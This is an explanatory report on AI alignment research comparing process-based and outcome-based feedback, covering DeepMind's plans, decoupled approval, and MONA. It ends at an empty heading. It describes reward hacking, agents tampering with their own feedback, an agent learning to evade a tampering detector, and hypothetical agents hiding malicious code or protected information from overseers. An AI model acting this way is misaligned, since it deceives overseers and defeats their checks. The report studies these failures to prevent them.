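# DeepMind's bet on process-based supervision and the test set by outcome-trained reasoning models

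## Rewarding steps or results, and the idea's place in DeepMind's 2022 plan

Process-based feedback trains an AI system by scoring each step it takes according to a judge's opinion of that step, while outcome-based feedback scores only the final result. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that learns from results alone may reach them by means its designers would reject. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, researchers working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) adopted process-based feedback as one component of their plan in 2022. That year a DeepMind team also compared the two kinds of feedback on school maths problems, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later proposed a stricter form of process-based feedback in *MONA*. From 2024, however, the developers of the leading models trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of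 steps before answering, largely on outcomes.

### One problem, marked twice

A language model is a program that continues a text with likely words, piece by piece, and it can write out a solution to a maths problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's comparison of the two kinds of feedback, includes a model's solution to the following problem. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly worked out that three outings at two masks each make six masks a day. It then claimed that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12.

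The answer, twelve, is right, but the step that produced it is nonsense. The lines a model writes up to and including its answer are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The two kinds of feedback evaluate this trace differently.

| Line of the solution | Outcome-based mark | Process-based mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
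| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The outcome column gives every line the same mark as the final answer, while the process column marks every line "incorrect" from the first serious mistake onward. If the model had instead reasoned soundly but made an error in the last multiplication and answered 14, all three outcome marks would be "incorrect", but the first line's process mark would stay the same.

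Reinforcement learning uses such marks to change the model. The model tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely next time. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of a solution as one action. If the reward depends on the answer alone, training on the mask solution makes every line more likely, including the one that treats a day as containing two days. Rewarding each line separately makes only the first line more likely.

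Marking answers is easy because every answer in this set of problems is a whole number, which a short program can compare with the known one. A reward from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. The team had no reliable program for marking steps, so they asked people to read solutions and flag the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or makes the right answer impossible to reach without undoing that step.

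Having people score outputs is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a reward model, which learns from labelled examples to score new outputs. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from labels that depend on the final answer. Its score partway through a solution is in effect an estimate of the chance that the final answer will be correct. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the steps and estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct. Researchers can use either to pick the best of many attempted solutions or to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning.

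The mask solution is harmless, and the team chose it as an especially bad example. But the score doesn't distinguish it from a sound solution, and it wouldn't distinguish worse behaviour either. A model that had found the answer key and copied out 12 would also earn full marks. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. The usual example in older work, including *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is an agent that exploits a bug in its training simulator. Farquhar and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which the hack is a plan of several steps that people cannot recognise as a hack.

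Training is process-based when the feedback depends on the steps themselves, so having a model write out its steps is not enough. Every model in the DeepMind comparison did so, but some learned from final answers only. Even when a person marks each step, the feedback is still based on the outcome if they mark a step up because it turned out well. Process-based training does not require reinforcement learning. A model that learns to imitate worked solutions written by people gets feedback on process, because its target is the whole solution rather than just the final number.

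Uesato and colleagues caution that the written reasoning trace need not match the computation that produced the answer. Most of that computation happens inside the neural network and is not graded. High marks for the written steps are therefore evidence that those steps are sound, but weaker evidence about the rest of the computation.

The distinction between rewarding steps and rewarding results also applies outside mathematics. In a maths problem, the only steps are lines of reasoning, but when a system sends messages or runs code, its steps are actions in the world. A judge can score each action separately or score only the final result.

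### Where the idea came from

Process-based feedback descends from an idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in December 2014. He imagined an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed, as opposed to a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best brings about some result. In chess, an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if different moves would win.

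Christiano accepted that this is a handicap, because the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. In exchange, he expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, the result is a listless agent, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its user and has reason to hide it. Hugh's job is also easier, because he judges one action at a time rather than the entire future that might follow from it. To address the handicap, Christiano proposed starting with a simple overseer and a simple agent and strengthening both together.

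Ought's essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, brought the vocabulary of process and outcome to a wider audience in April 2022. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and Stuhlmüller and Byun cared about tasks such as reviewing a scientific literature, where a reader trusts the conclusion because of how the reviewer reached it. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum, from systems made of pieces that people understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to systems that developers optimise end to end for the final result. Their example of trust in process was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go on, but they expected it to unfold properly because they understood its parts and the deployment plan.

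Another of their examples, closer to the later debate, is an AI that advises a business. It could learn from returns and come to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. Or it could learn to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them. A mixed design would restrict the adviser to decisions that look good beforehand, and use a prediction of long-run results to choose among those that look about equally good. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two.

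Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. It would let people use AI on questions whose results come too late or never, such as forecasts over decades and government policy. It would also remove the danger of a system gaming the measure of its results. But in their essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun said it was "up in the air" which approach would win. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had begun with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end ones that worked much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected the same pressure everywhere, because tuning every part of an understandable system to improve one overall number raises that number but makes the parts lose their separate meaning. They added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps.

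DeepMind appears to have got the idea from Christiano independently of Ought. Ought's essay claimed almost no new ideas, and credited whatever was new mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher who also commented on a draft. Later in 2022 Uesato became a lead author of the maths comparison, which cites Stuhlmüller and Byun for the framing. Rohin Shah, who led DeepMind's Alignment team and is the senior author of *MONA*, is fairly sure that he got the idea from Christiano or Christiano's blog posts, and also from Uesato, who he believes got it from Christiano. *MONA*'s other authors got it from Shah, Uesato or both.

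The idea changed over time. Christiano described how an agent should choose its actions, Ought described how to build a system out of understandable parts, and the maths comparison was about which labels to train on. So evidence about one version does not necessarily apply to the others. Shah has said that one purpose of *MONA* was to separate the safety idea from other things that had come to be called process supervision.

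### What the slides contained

The idea first appeared in DeepMind's public plans in May 2022, when DeepMind advertised for researchers to join two safety teams. The Alignment team was to generate approaches through many small projects, and the Scalable Alignment team was to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models. One of the Alignment team's projects was a test of how useful process-based feedback is on an existing benchmark. Another was a study of threats that arise when AI becomes so sophisticated that people can no longer judge its reasoning, only its outcomes.

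The plan comes from a talk that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the Alignment team, gave at SERI MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. People often date the plan to 2022, which is nearly right. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), an index of the team's posts that has grown since 2022, dates the slides to 7 March 2023 ("Vika" is Krakovna's name on the forum). She called the talk recent at the time, and her overview of the risks reuses a picture from a post of 1 November 2022, so the talk most likely took place between that day and March. Its basic division of alignment work goes back to a post she wrote in June 2022.

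That division separates "components", the elements of an aligned system, from "enablers", which make the components easier to get right. The components are grouped into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving the system a training signal that rewards what its designers actually want. Inner alignment means making sure the trained system also pursues that aim in new situations. Process-based feedback is under outer alignment, next to scalable oversight, which covers methods for helping people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. The slides' two examples of scalable oversight are DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot and debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Under inner alignment are red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, and work on systems that learn the wrong goal from good training data. The enablers include interpretability,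 the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

This placement fits the risk the team had in mind. Krakovna described the main source of risk as a mix of specification gaming, which is close to what others call reward hacking, and learning a wrong goal. Together they could produce a system that seeks power and hides that it is doing so. Feedback on steps is meant to prevent specification gaming, and on the slides other work has to deal with wrong goals.

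Krakovna listed process-based feedback as a project of the Scalable Alignment team, which Geoffrey Irving led, but the May 2022 advertisement assigned it to the Alignment team. The project may have moved between the teams, or they may have shared it. Irving co-wrote the maths comparison with eight others.

Process-based feedback was a DeepMind bet only in the loose sense that some of the company's safety researchers worked on it because they expected it to be useful. Krakovna's summary lists scalable oversight, interpretability and capability evaluations as "particularly big bets", but not process-based feedback. She stated that the talk gave the alignment team's views, that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it, and that it was unfinished work and not a complete plan. She later changed the post's title because some readers had taken the slides for everything the team had thought about.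 She also said that her team was less confident than OpenAI that the components would work by default, and relied more on the enablers.

### Four claims

What they and their predecessors expected to gain was really several things, and some could come true without the others. The claims are these.

1. Step feedback can match outcome feedback in performance. Ought's own history of the field counts against this one, and so does MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert play at Go, chess and shogi with no human data. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where anyone can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout but only a specialist could say whether a given design step was good. The claim is weakest where the system knows more than its judges.

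2. Step feedback yields reasoning that is sound and that people can read. A direct measure is trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning trace contains at least one wrong step; the mask problem would count as one such error. In the 2022 comparison, models trained only on final answers did worse on this measure than models trained on steps, though their answers were about as good.

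3. Step feedback removes the motive to tamper, that is, to corrupt the source of one's own feedback in order to be rated well. The reasoning is that a later change in the judge cannot raise the score of a step that the judge has already marked. School maths offers almost nothing to tamper with, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their problems were too narrow for studying some safety questions, so a test needs a different setting.

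4. Step feedback will be usable on long tasks whose results are hard to judge. This depends on breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, which Ought called the fundamental problem. There was one encouraging precedent by 2022. Researchers had trained a model to summarise whole books by having people supervise summaries of parts, when collecting enough judgements of whole-book summaries would have cost far too much. Summaries of chapters add up to a summary of a book fairly naturally, and it is much less clear what the chapters of a thirty-year policy forecast would be. The fourth claim could still hold if the first one fails, because on a task with no usable measure of results there is no outcome-trained competitor to match.

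## Why rewarding steps was expected to be safer

The safety case depends mostly on the claim about tampering, which Uesato and colleagues made in the closing discussion of their 2022 maths paper. They also offered a rule of thumb that outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback suits the rest. They presented the safety argument as a motivation that still needed empirical support.

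### The argument, premise by premise

The first argument is that step feedback favours reasoning people can follow, because annotators have no grounds for marking a step correct if they don't understand it. Outcome feedback doesn't filter out reasoning this way, so if the easiest route to a high score is a strategy nobody understands, training will tend to produce it. Reasoning that people can't follow can be a problem even when the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues mention question answering, where users can hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

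The next premise is that training is safer when the reward for a step doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose an assistant talks to the same user for months, and its developers train it to maximise the user's total reported satisfaction. It can raise satisfaction by being more helpful, or by nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to predict and cater to. In the extreme case, a system gains enough power to take over the process that produces its ratings. If developers instead reward each action according to the user's evaluation of that action, a later shift in the user's tastes adds nothing to the reward of the action that caused it. Training then doesn't push the assistant to change the user's tastes, though Uesato and colleagues don't claim that it prevents such changes.

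An alternative to rewarding steps is to keep outcome feedback and repair the measure whenever someone catches the system cheating, which leaves undetected cheating in place. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI that runs most of a trading firm and finds small changes to the profit calculation that inflate the result. The firm could detect this by regularly selling everything and counting the cash, but selling hard-to-trade assets is expensive, so the firm loses a lot of money before anyone notices. Influence over a user's tastes is even harder to detect, because it is unclear how anyone would measure it and many harmless-looking choices can add up. Such repairs may fix the most visible problems without fixing the cause. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah later designed MONA to address cheating that people don't notice.

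### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. An assistant takes three steps on a user's behalf. The user rates each step from 0 to 1 before it takes effect, and at the end rates overall satisfaction out of 10. An honest assistant just helps. A steering assistant first talks the user into simpler tastes. The user doesn't much like that step, but is easier to please afterwards.

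| What training rewards | Honest assistant | Steering assistant | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final satisfaction | 6 | 9 | Steering |
| Sum of the step ratings | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.5 | Steering |
| First step's own rating | 0.8 | 0.5 | Honest |

Rewarding final satisfaction favours steering, as the argument predicts. Rewarding the sum of the step ratings also favours steering, even though all of that feedback is about steps and the user gave the steering a low rating. The inflated ratings for the later steps make up for the low first one. Honesty earns more reward only if the first step is rewarded on its own rating alone.

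In what this report calls ordinary RL, training credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that come after it, and often multiplies those later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The first step is then worth 0.5 + γ + γ² if the assistant steers and 0.8 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² if it doesn't, so training favors steering once γ exceeds about 0.82. A lower γ protects the user in this example, but with any γ above zero, training would still favor steering if the later gain were large enough. Setting γ to zero gives myopic optimization, in which training credits each step only with its own immediate reward, so no later gain can make up for a low rating.

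So a developer chooses separately what the feedback depends on and whether training credits earlier steps with later reward. The tampering argument holds only if the feedback depends on a judgement of the step and credit is myopic, meaning that a step gets no credit for later reward. Uesato and colleagues leave the second condition implicit, but their own reinforcement learning on step scores meets it by treating each step as a separate episode.

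Myopic credit is not enough by itself either. Suppose the user fills in all three ratings at the end, after their tastes have been altered, and now gives the steering step 1.0. That is higher than the honest step's 0.8, even without counting later rewards. If the only reward were the final satisfaction score, myopic credit would give the first two steps no reward, so the assistant would learn nothing about them.

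In myopic optimization, a judge can still rate a step highly because they expect it to be useful later. This is the "non-myopic approval" in MONA's name. Training then takes the future into account through the judge's forecast, and what actually happens later does not affect the rating.

### Decoupled approval

The user in the example rated each step before it took effect. But ratings often arrive afterwards, and then a step can corrupt its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to solve this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The same six DeepMind researchers, including Krakovna, also wrote *REALab*.

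In their model, an agent in state *s* asks the supervisor about an action *k*. The supervisor's true rating is δ(*s*, *k*), which already accounts for the action's long-run consequences. But the agent observes δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where the offset *c* depends on the state the world has reached by then. The simplest example is an agent that can press a button to increase its own score.

An agent normally gets feedback on the action it has just taken. The reward is the action's true rating plus any offset the action produced, so if tampering produces a large offset, training reinforces tampering. Myopic optimization does not prevent this, because the offset is part of the immediate reward.

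One remedy is to have the agent describe each action in words and wait for a person to score it before carrying it out. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because a person would have to be present at every step. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the set of probabilities it uses to choose actions. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. Training then changes the probability of the action it asked about.

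To continue the invented example, suppose steering makes the user add 1 to their next rating. Without decoupling, steering gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which beats the honest step's 0.8. With decoupling, the user still adds 1 whenever the assistant has just steered, but does so whichever action they are rating. The honest step gets 1.8 and steering gets 1.5 if the assistant has just steered, and they get 0.8 and 0.5 if it hasn't, so the honest step leads by 0.3 in both cases.

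The general proof takes one line. For learning algorithms of the kind called policy gradients, the average update is:

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)]

Here E means an average, π(*k*|*s*) is the probability that the agent chooses *k*, and ∇log π(*k*|*s*) is the direction in which to adjust the neural network to make *k* more likely. The offset separates out because it depends on the action the agent took, and the agent drew *k* independently of that action. The last average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one. This leaves the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted ratings.

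To test this, the team used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent can interfere with its own feedback. The feedback is a number represented by the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. The agent's task is to collect apples. Small ones are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The team counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Where the table below gives two figures, the first is for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and the second is for policy gradients.

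| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| RL on a reward the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with ordinary RL headed for the blocks and ignored the apples. The myopic agents gained nothing from a detour to tamper, so they collected apples until they came close to a block, then grabbed it. Myopic credit therefore removed most of the tampering, and decoupling removed much of the rest. The 6% for an agent with a secure reward is a reasonable baseline, since that agent had no reason to tamper and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident.

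The detector's failure supports the premise about patching, because it shows that a detector that works on existing behaviour can stop working once an agent is trained against it. The team trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent with penalties from this detector. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

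The evidence is weaker on human supervision. Each result averages two training runs, and the supervisor was a network that the team had already trained on the true rewards. The approval agents scored highly partly because this network's ratings were accurate and plentiful, whereas human ratings would be inaccurate and scarce. Decoupling may also make the ratings harder to give, because people have to judge actions whose effects they never see.

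The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Some actions specifically raise their own ratings. For example, if the assistant persuades the user that being steered is pleasant, the user will rate steering higher but other steps no higher than before. They also point out that a single action may be large, such as an instruction that sets off a long series of smaller movements. Such an action could include all the steps of tampering, and myopic credit would then not be enough.

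### Ought's broader argument

Ought wanted to do more than change how training assigns credit. Stuhlmüller and Byun favoured systems made of understandable parts, each chosen because developers have good reason to think it does its job. They observed that nobody can write down an objective such as "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use substitutes that reward things for seeming good. As AI improves, more effort goes into raising the scores on these substitutes, and if the easiest way to do that is to corrupt a sensor or an institution, it will eventually happen. A system of understandable parts would avoid this pressure and leave less opaque computation in which to hide knowledge from its developers.

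Stuhlmüller and Byun are also concerned about which abilities AI will acquire first. It is easy to collect data on what keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation, but hard to collect data on the long-run effects of policies, so outcome training improves persuasion much sooner than it improves government. They expect this problem to merge with the safety problem in the long run. If outcome training is the only method, people will either be unable to use AI for most of what matters to them or use very capable systems with flawed objectives.

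The argument that such systems would last is less convincing. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested that a process-based system could protect its own structure. One part would propose changes, and another would reject any that improved the overall score but made the parts harder to understand. They admitted that this would be less stable than outcome training. A reader of the essay asked why maintainers under pressure to improve the overall score would include such a check. The reader thought cost savings were a better hope, since many robots could share one general vision network instead of each being trained from scratch.

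Another reader doubted that process-based systems are easier to understand once they become complicated. Thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment, so people might do better to focus their limited attention on specifying the outcome. This objection is fair for tasks whose outcomes people can specify, but much weaker for the forecasts and policy decisions that Ought had in mind.

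### Steps that only look good

In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a version that demands less than Ought's, mostly in a long exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. An AI thinks for a limited time about what to do next, does it and repeats. Occasionally, reviewers stop it before it acts, have it generate several alternative steps, and train it towards the one they like best, without knowing how any of them would turn out. The AI could still misbehave, but the reviewers are "never giving gradient updates toward doing the dastardly stuff". Karnofsky hoped only that if training doesn't reinforce bad behaviour, there is a chance the AI won't behave badly.

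Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, first found the name misleading, because each step the AI outputs is the outcome of thinking that nobody sees. Under Karnofsky's rules, the AI could think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending one email, and the reviewers would judge only the email.

Byrnes also described a case in which training does reward bad behaviour. An AI with unrestricted internet access is asked to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor used in cars. It hacks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose an excellent first step. By rewarding the proposal, the reviewers also reward the hacking. Karnofsky replied that the AI could generate its alternatives without a browser or other tools during a review, and use them freely the rest of the time. Byrnes's final account of the method similarly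 requires that training never pass a reward back through a period in which the AI acted on the world and the consequences played out. Karnofsky's reply works, but it makes the method depend on where a step begins and ends.

With that condition in place, Byrnes accepted that the method solves its intended problem, in which an AI does slightly better through a little unnoticed power-seeking, training reinforces this, and the behaviour grows. But the method still rewards steps that look better than they are. If the assistant in the invented example presents its steering as friendly advice and gets 0.9, training favours that step over the honest one, which gets 0.8, even with myopic credit. Byrnes expects explanations written for reviewers to become manipulative over time, and even false where reviewers cannot check them. Karnofsky thought this much less dangerous than an AI that learns to escape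 control, and Byrnes tended to agree.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagreed about how much danger would remain. Byrnes worried about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns the wrong goals, a problem DeepMind's slides left to other work. Reviewers care partly about what an AI's actions will lead to, so the AI has to predict those effects to predict what reviewers will approve. It might then come to care about the effects themselves. Training would not correct this as long as caring about them also helped it win approval, and a capable AI might not act against its developers until it was too late to correct it. Karnofsky considered this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding bad behaviour directly.

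They disagreed partly because they expected developers to build advanced AI in different ways. Byrnes expected reinforcement learning to be central, and thought Karnofsky was counting on systems that learn mostly by imitating human text. Karnofsky answered that his argument would hold even for an AI trained entirely by reinforcement learning, provided that all of that training was process-based. The leading reasoning models do not meet that condition. A reader of Byrnes's post suspected that a sufficiently capable agent would come to optimise over longer periods anyway.

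### The cost in performance

Byrnes felt more strongly about the loss of performance, which he thought would be very high for advanced systems and possibly prohibitive. To show how odd myopic optimization is, he asked the reader to imagine writing every email believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but an AI trained this way has no reason to care whether the project succeeds, so any progress has to come from the reviewers' judgement.

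Reviewers often won't know enough to judge a proposed step. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but to reward it properly, the reviewers have to recognise that it is better than a thousand similar-looking questions. They might have to redo much of the project themselves to do that. The chip-design example involves the same difficulty.

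Information-gathering is especially hard to supervise. The AI may propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The reviewers cannot see whether it is unsure, so they can only reward requests that seem likely to clear up its confusion. Byrnes's last example is move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that was effective for reasons human experts did not see. Rewarding moves that experts approve of would discourage moves like that.

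One reply is that recognising a good step is usually easier than thinking of one, so an AI that learns to produce what its judges like best can still do better than the judges could. Most people can tell a good story from a bad one, even if they couldn't write a good one. This seems right, but in the bolt example the judge lacks the context even to recognise the good step. Uesato and colleagues accept that process-based feedback will be competitive in general only if people come to understand more. They suggest working with experts, training the judges and giving them AI assistance. This assistance could be debate, or it could be amplification, in which the judge uses the AI being trained to help evaluate its work. The method's performance therefore depends heavily on progress in scalable oversight.

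Byrnes limited his criticism to future systems built around reinforcement learning. He allowed that process-based supervision might not make the AI of 2023 less capable, and might even make it more capable, because that AI was not yet very good at working things out or learning from its mistakes. Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, granted that outcome-based training seemed "more 'powerful'" in the abstract, but took some comfort that the most capable systems had so far had little of it, which remained true until 2024.

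## How MONA rewards one step at a time

Uesato and colleagues' tampering argument implicitly requires that a step get no credit for rewards that arrive later. This condition is the core of MONA, which aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues define this as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, all of which are necessary and none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might cover a camera so that it can cheat unseen. Covering the camera earns nothing by itself, and cheating in full view would end the game.

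MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues still consider it progress, because they think single steps are easier to judge and less dangerous than long series of them. One step gives an agent few ways to interfere with its own evaluation, and designers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage. A long series can lead the agent into new situations, where it is much harder for people to predict what an action will do.

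### Three objectives

At step *i* the agent is in a state *s*ᵢ, which is everything about its situation that bears on what happens next. It chooses an action *a* and receives a reward *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*). Training adjusts the agent's policy so that it chooses the action with the highest value of one of these quantities:

| Training method | What the action at step *i* should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …] |
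| Myopic optimization | *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) |
| MONA | *r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) |

In the first row, *r*ᵢ₊₁ is the reward at the next step, and the sum runs to the last step of the task. E is an average over what might happen if the agent keeps following its policy, and γ is the discount factor. Setting γ to zero removes the bracket and gives the second row.

MONA splits the reward in two. The immediate reward *r*ᴵ is for what the action achieves right away, and it is zero for most intermediate steps. The approval *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For example, if an agent building a website starts by sketching the database, the sketch earns no immediate reward, but an overseer who thinks it will make the remaining work easier can give it high approval. In practice, designers can supply a single number that covers both,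 as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiments with language models.

### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects. The agent has a control incentive over a quantity when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards its objective.

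Under ordinary RL, every later reward counts, and the present action affects all of them by changing the states in between. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the present step's immediate reward and approval count. The action still changes later states, but those states don't affect either one, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It does have an incentive to control its present approval, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well, but it has no reason to arrange for high approval later.

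Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that developers train to make money using a computer. The agent comes up with the idea of emailing ransomware, which locks the victims' files until they pay. The developers scan outgoing code and penalise anything malicious. With ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the profits that follow reinforce the compression. MONA rewards compression only if the overseer thinks at that moment that it is useful. This safeguard works even if the overseer has never thought of compression as a danger, as long as they see no particular reason to prefer it.

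However, giving a model no reason to prefer a step is weaker than giving it a reason to reject the step. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, pressed David Lindner on this in June 2025. If the overseer rates a step that prepares a hack as highly as an honest step, training is neutral between them, and the result depends on what the model tended to do beforehand. Lindner answered that preparations for a hack usually look odd, so even an unreliable overseer will tend to rate them a little lower. That seems right for covering a camera, but it is less reassuring for compressing a file, which people routinely do for good reasons.

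### Foresight from the overseer

An agent can learn to plan for the future even if it gets no credit for what happens later. In their post introducing the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways that training can make an agent take the future into account. The usual one is "foresight-via-optimization", in which the agent tries things and training passes credit for later rewards back to the earlier steps that led to them. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from this process, which works whether or not anyone understands why those steps led to reward.

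In "foresight-via-reward", a person predicts which actions will be useful later and rewards them at once. MONA takes all its deliberate foresight from this source. The agent can still carry out a long plan, provided that each step looks to the overseer like a sensible part of one. It can also do things the overseer couldn't do, by working faster and on a larger scale, or by finding a new strategy and explaining why it would work. (Some planning can appear without either kind of foresight. Language models learn to predict only the next piece of text, but they write coherent paragraphs because they imitate people who planned theirs.)

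Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight tries to widen the beam, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to leave it. The two are complementary, since a MONA agent can be more useful when people can evaluate more strategies.

### Six ways to build the approval

The overseer's approval must depend on how good an action seems, not on what happens after the agent takes it. Otherwise, later states affect the reward again, and the agent regains an incentive to control them. This rules out raising a step's score because it turned out well, as well as the common shortcut of working out step scores backwards from results.

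The rule still leaves a good deal of choice, and Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, listed here from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next | The agent can make an action look more useful than it is |
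| Delegates the prediction to a research team or prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward earned | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and judges the consequences | Permits any hack that works in the simulator |
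| Has the agent finish the task in reality, and calculates credit as ordinary RL would | The method is now ordinary RL |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it for their main experiments. They think the first is probably too strict. With either option, the overseer can ask the agent to explain why its action is a good idea. This helps the overseer follow unfamiliar plans, but it also gives the agent another chance to mislead the overseer within a single step.

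One of the paper's test tasks shows the danger of delegating most clearly. An agent summarises a loan application and then makes a decision from the summary alone. The designers don't want the applicant's nationality to influence the decision. Suppose the agent hides the nationality in the wording of the summary, and the overseer bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the decision will score. If some traders spot the hidden information and correctly bet on a high score, the overseer will unknowingly reward the hack.

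Filan drew a more general lesson from cases like this. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a step leads to high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both the reward and the cheating behind it will refuse. MONA fails when the overseer can predict the reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, an agent might set up a company with a stated profit target. The overseer can see that the company will pursue the target but not what it will do to reach it. Lindner agreed that approving such a step reintroduces the outcome reward, and said he had no general solution. He expects this partial knowledge to be rarer than the two safe cases, but he offered only intuition to support that.

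For agents that use a computer, Shah would slightly relax the ban on judging a step by its consequences. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, he gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table and an inattentive overseer who approves a click on the "Menu" link. He would let the overseer see the page that loads immediately after each click, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many silly mistakes. A step could then corrupt its own rating, the problem decoupled approval was meant to solve, but only if the corruption took effect immediately.

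The overseer can't learn freely from outcomes either. One commenter suggested having a trusted but weaker model make the decisions, while a stronger model advises it and earns reward only when the weaker model approves. The weaker model could then learn over time which advice works. Shah objected that a weaker model trained to solve the task would learn to accept whatever the stronger one proposed, and would no longer constrain it. The commenter replied that a lightly trained overseer would still be safer than the agent. Another participant thought light training would be safer than heavy training, "but not a lot safer", and wanted a theoretical reason to expect safety.

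### How long a step should be

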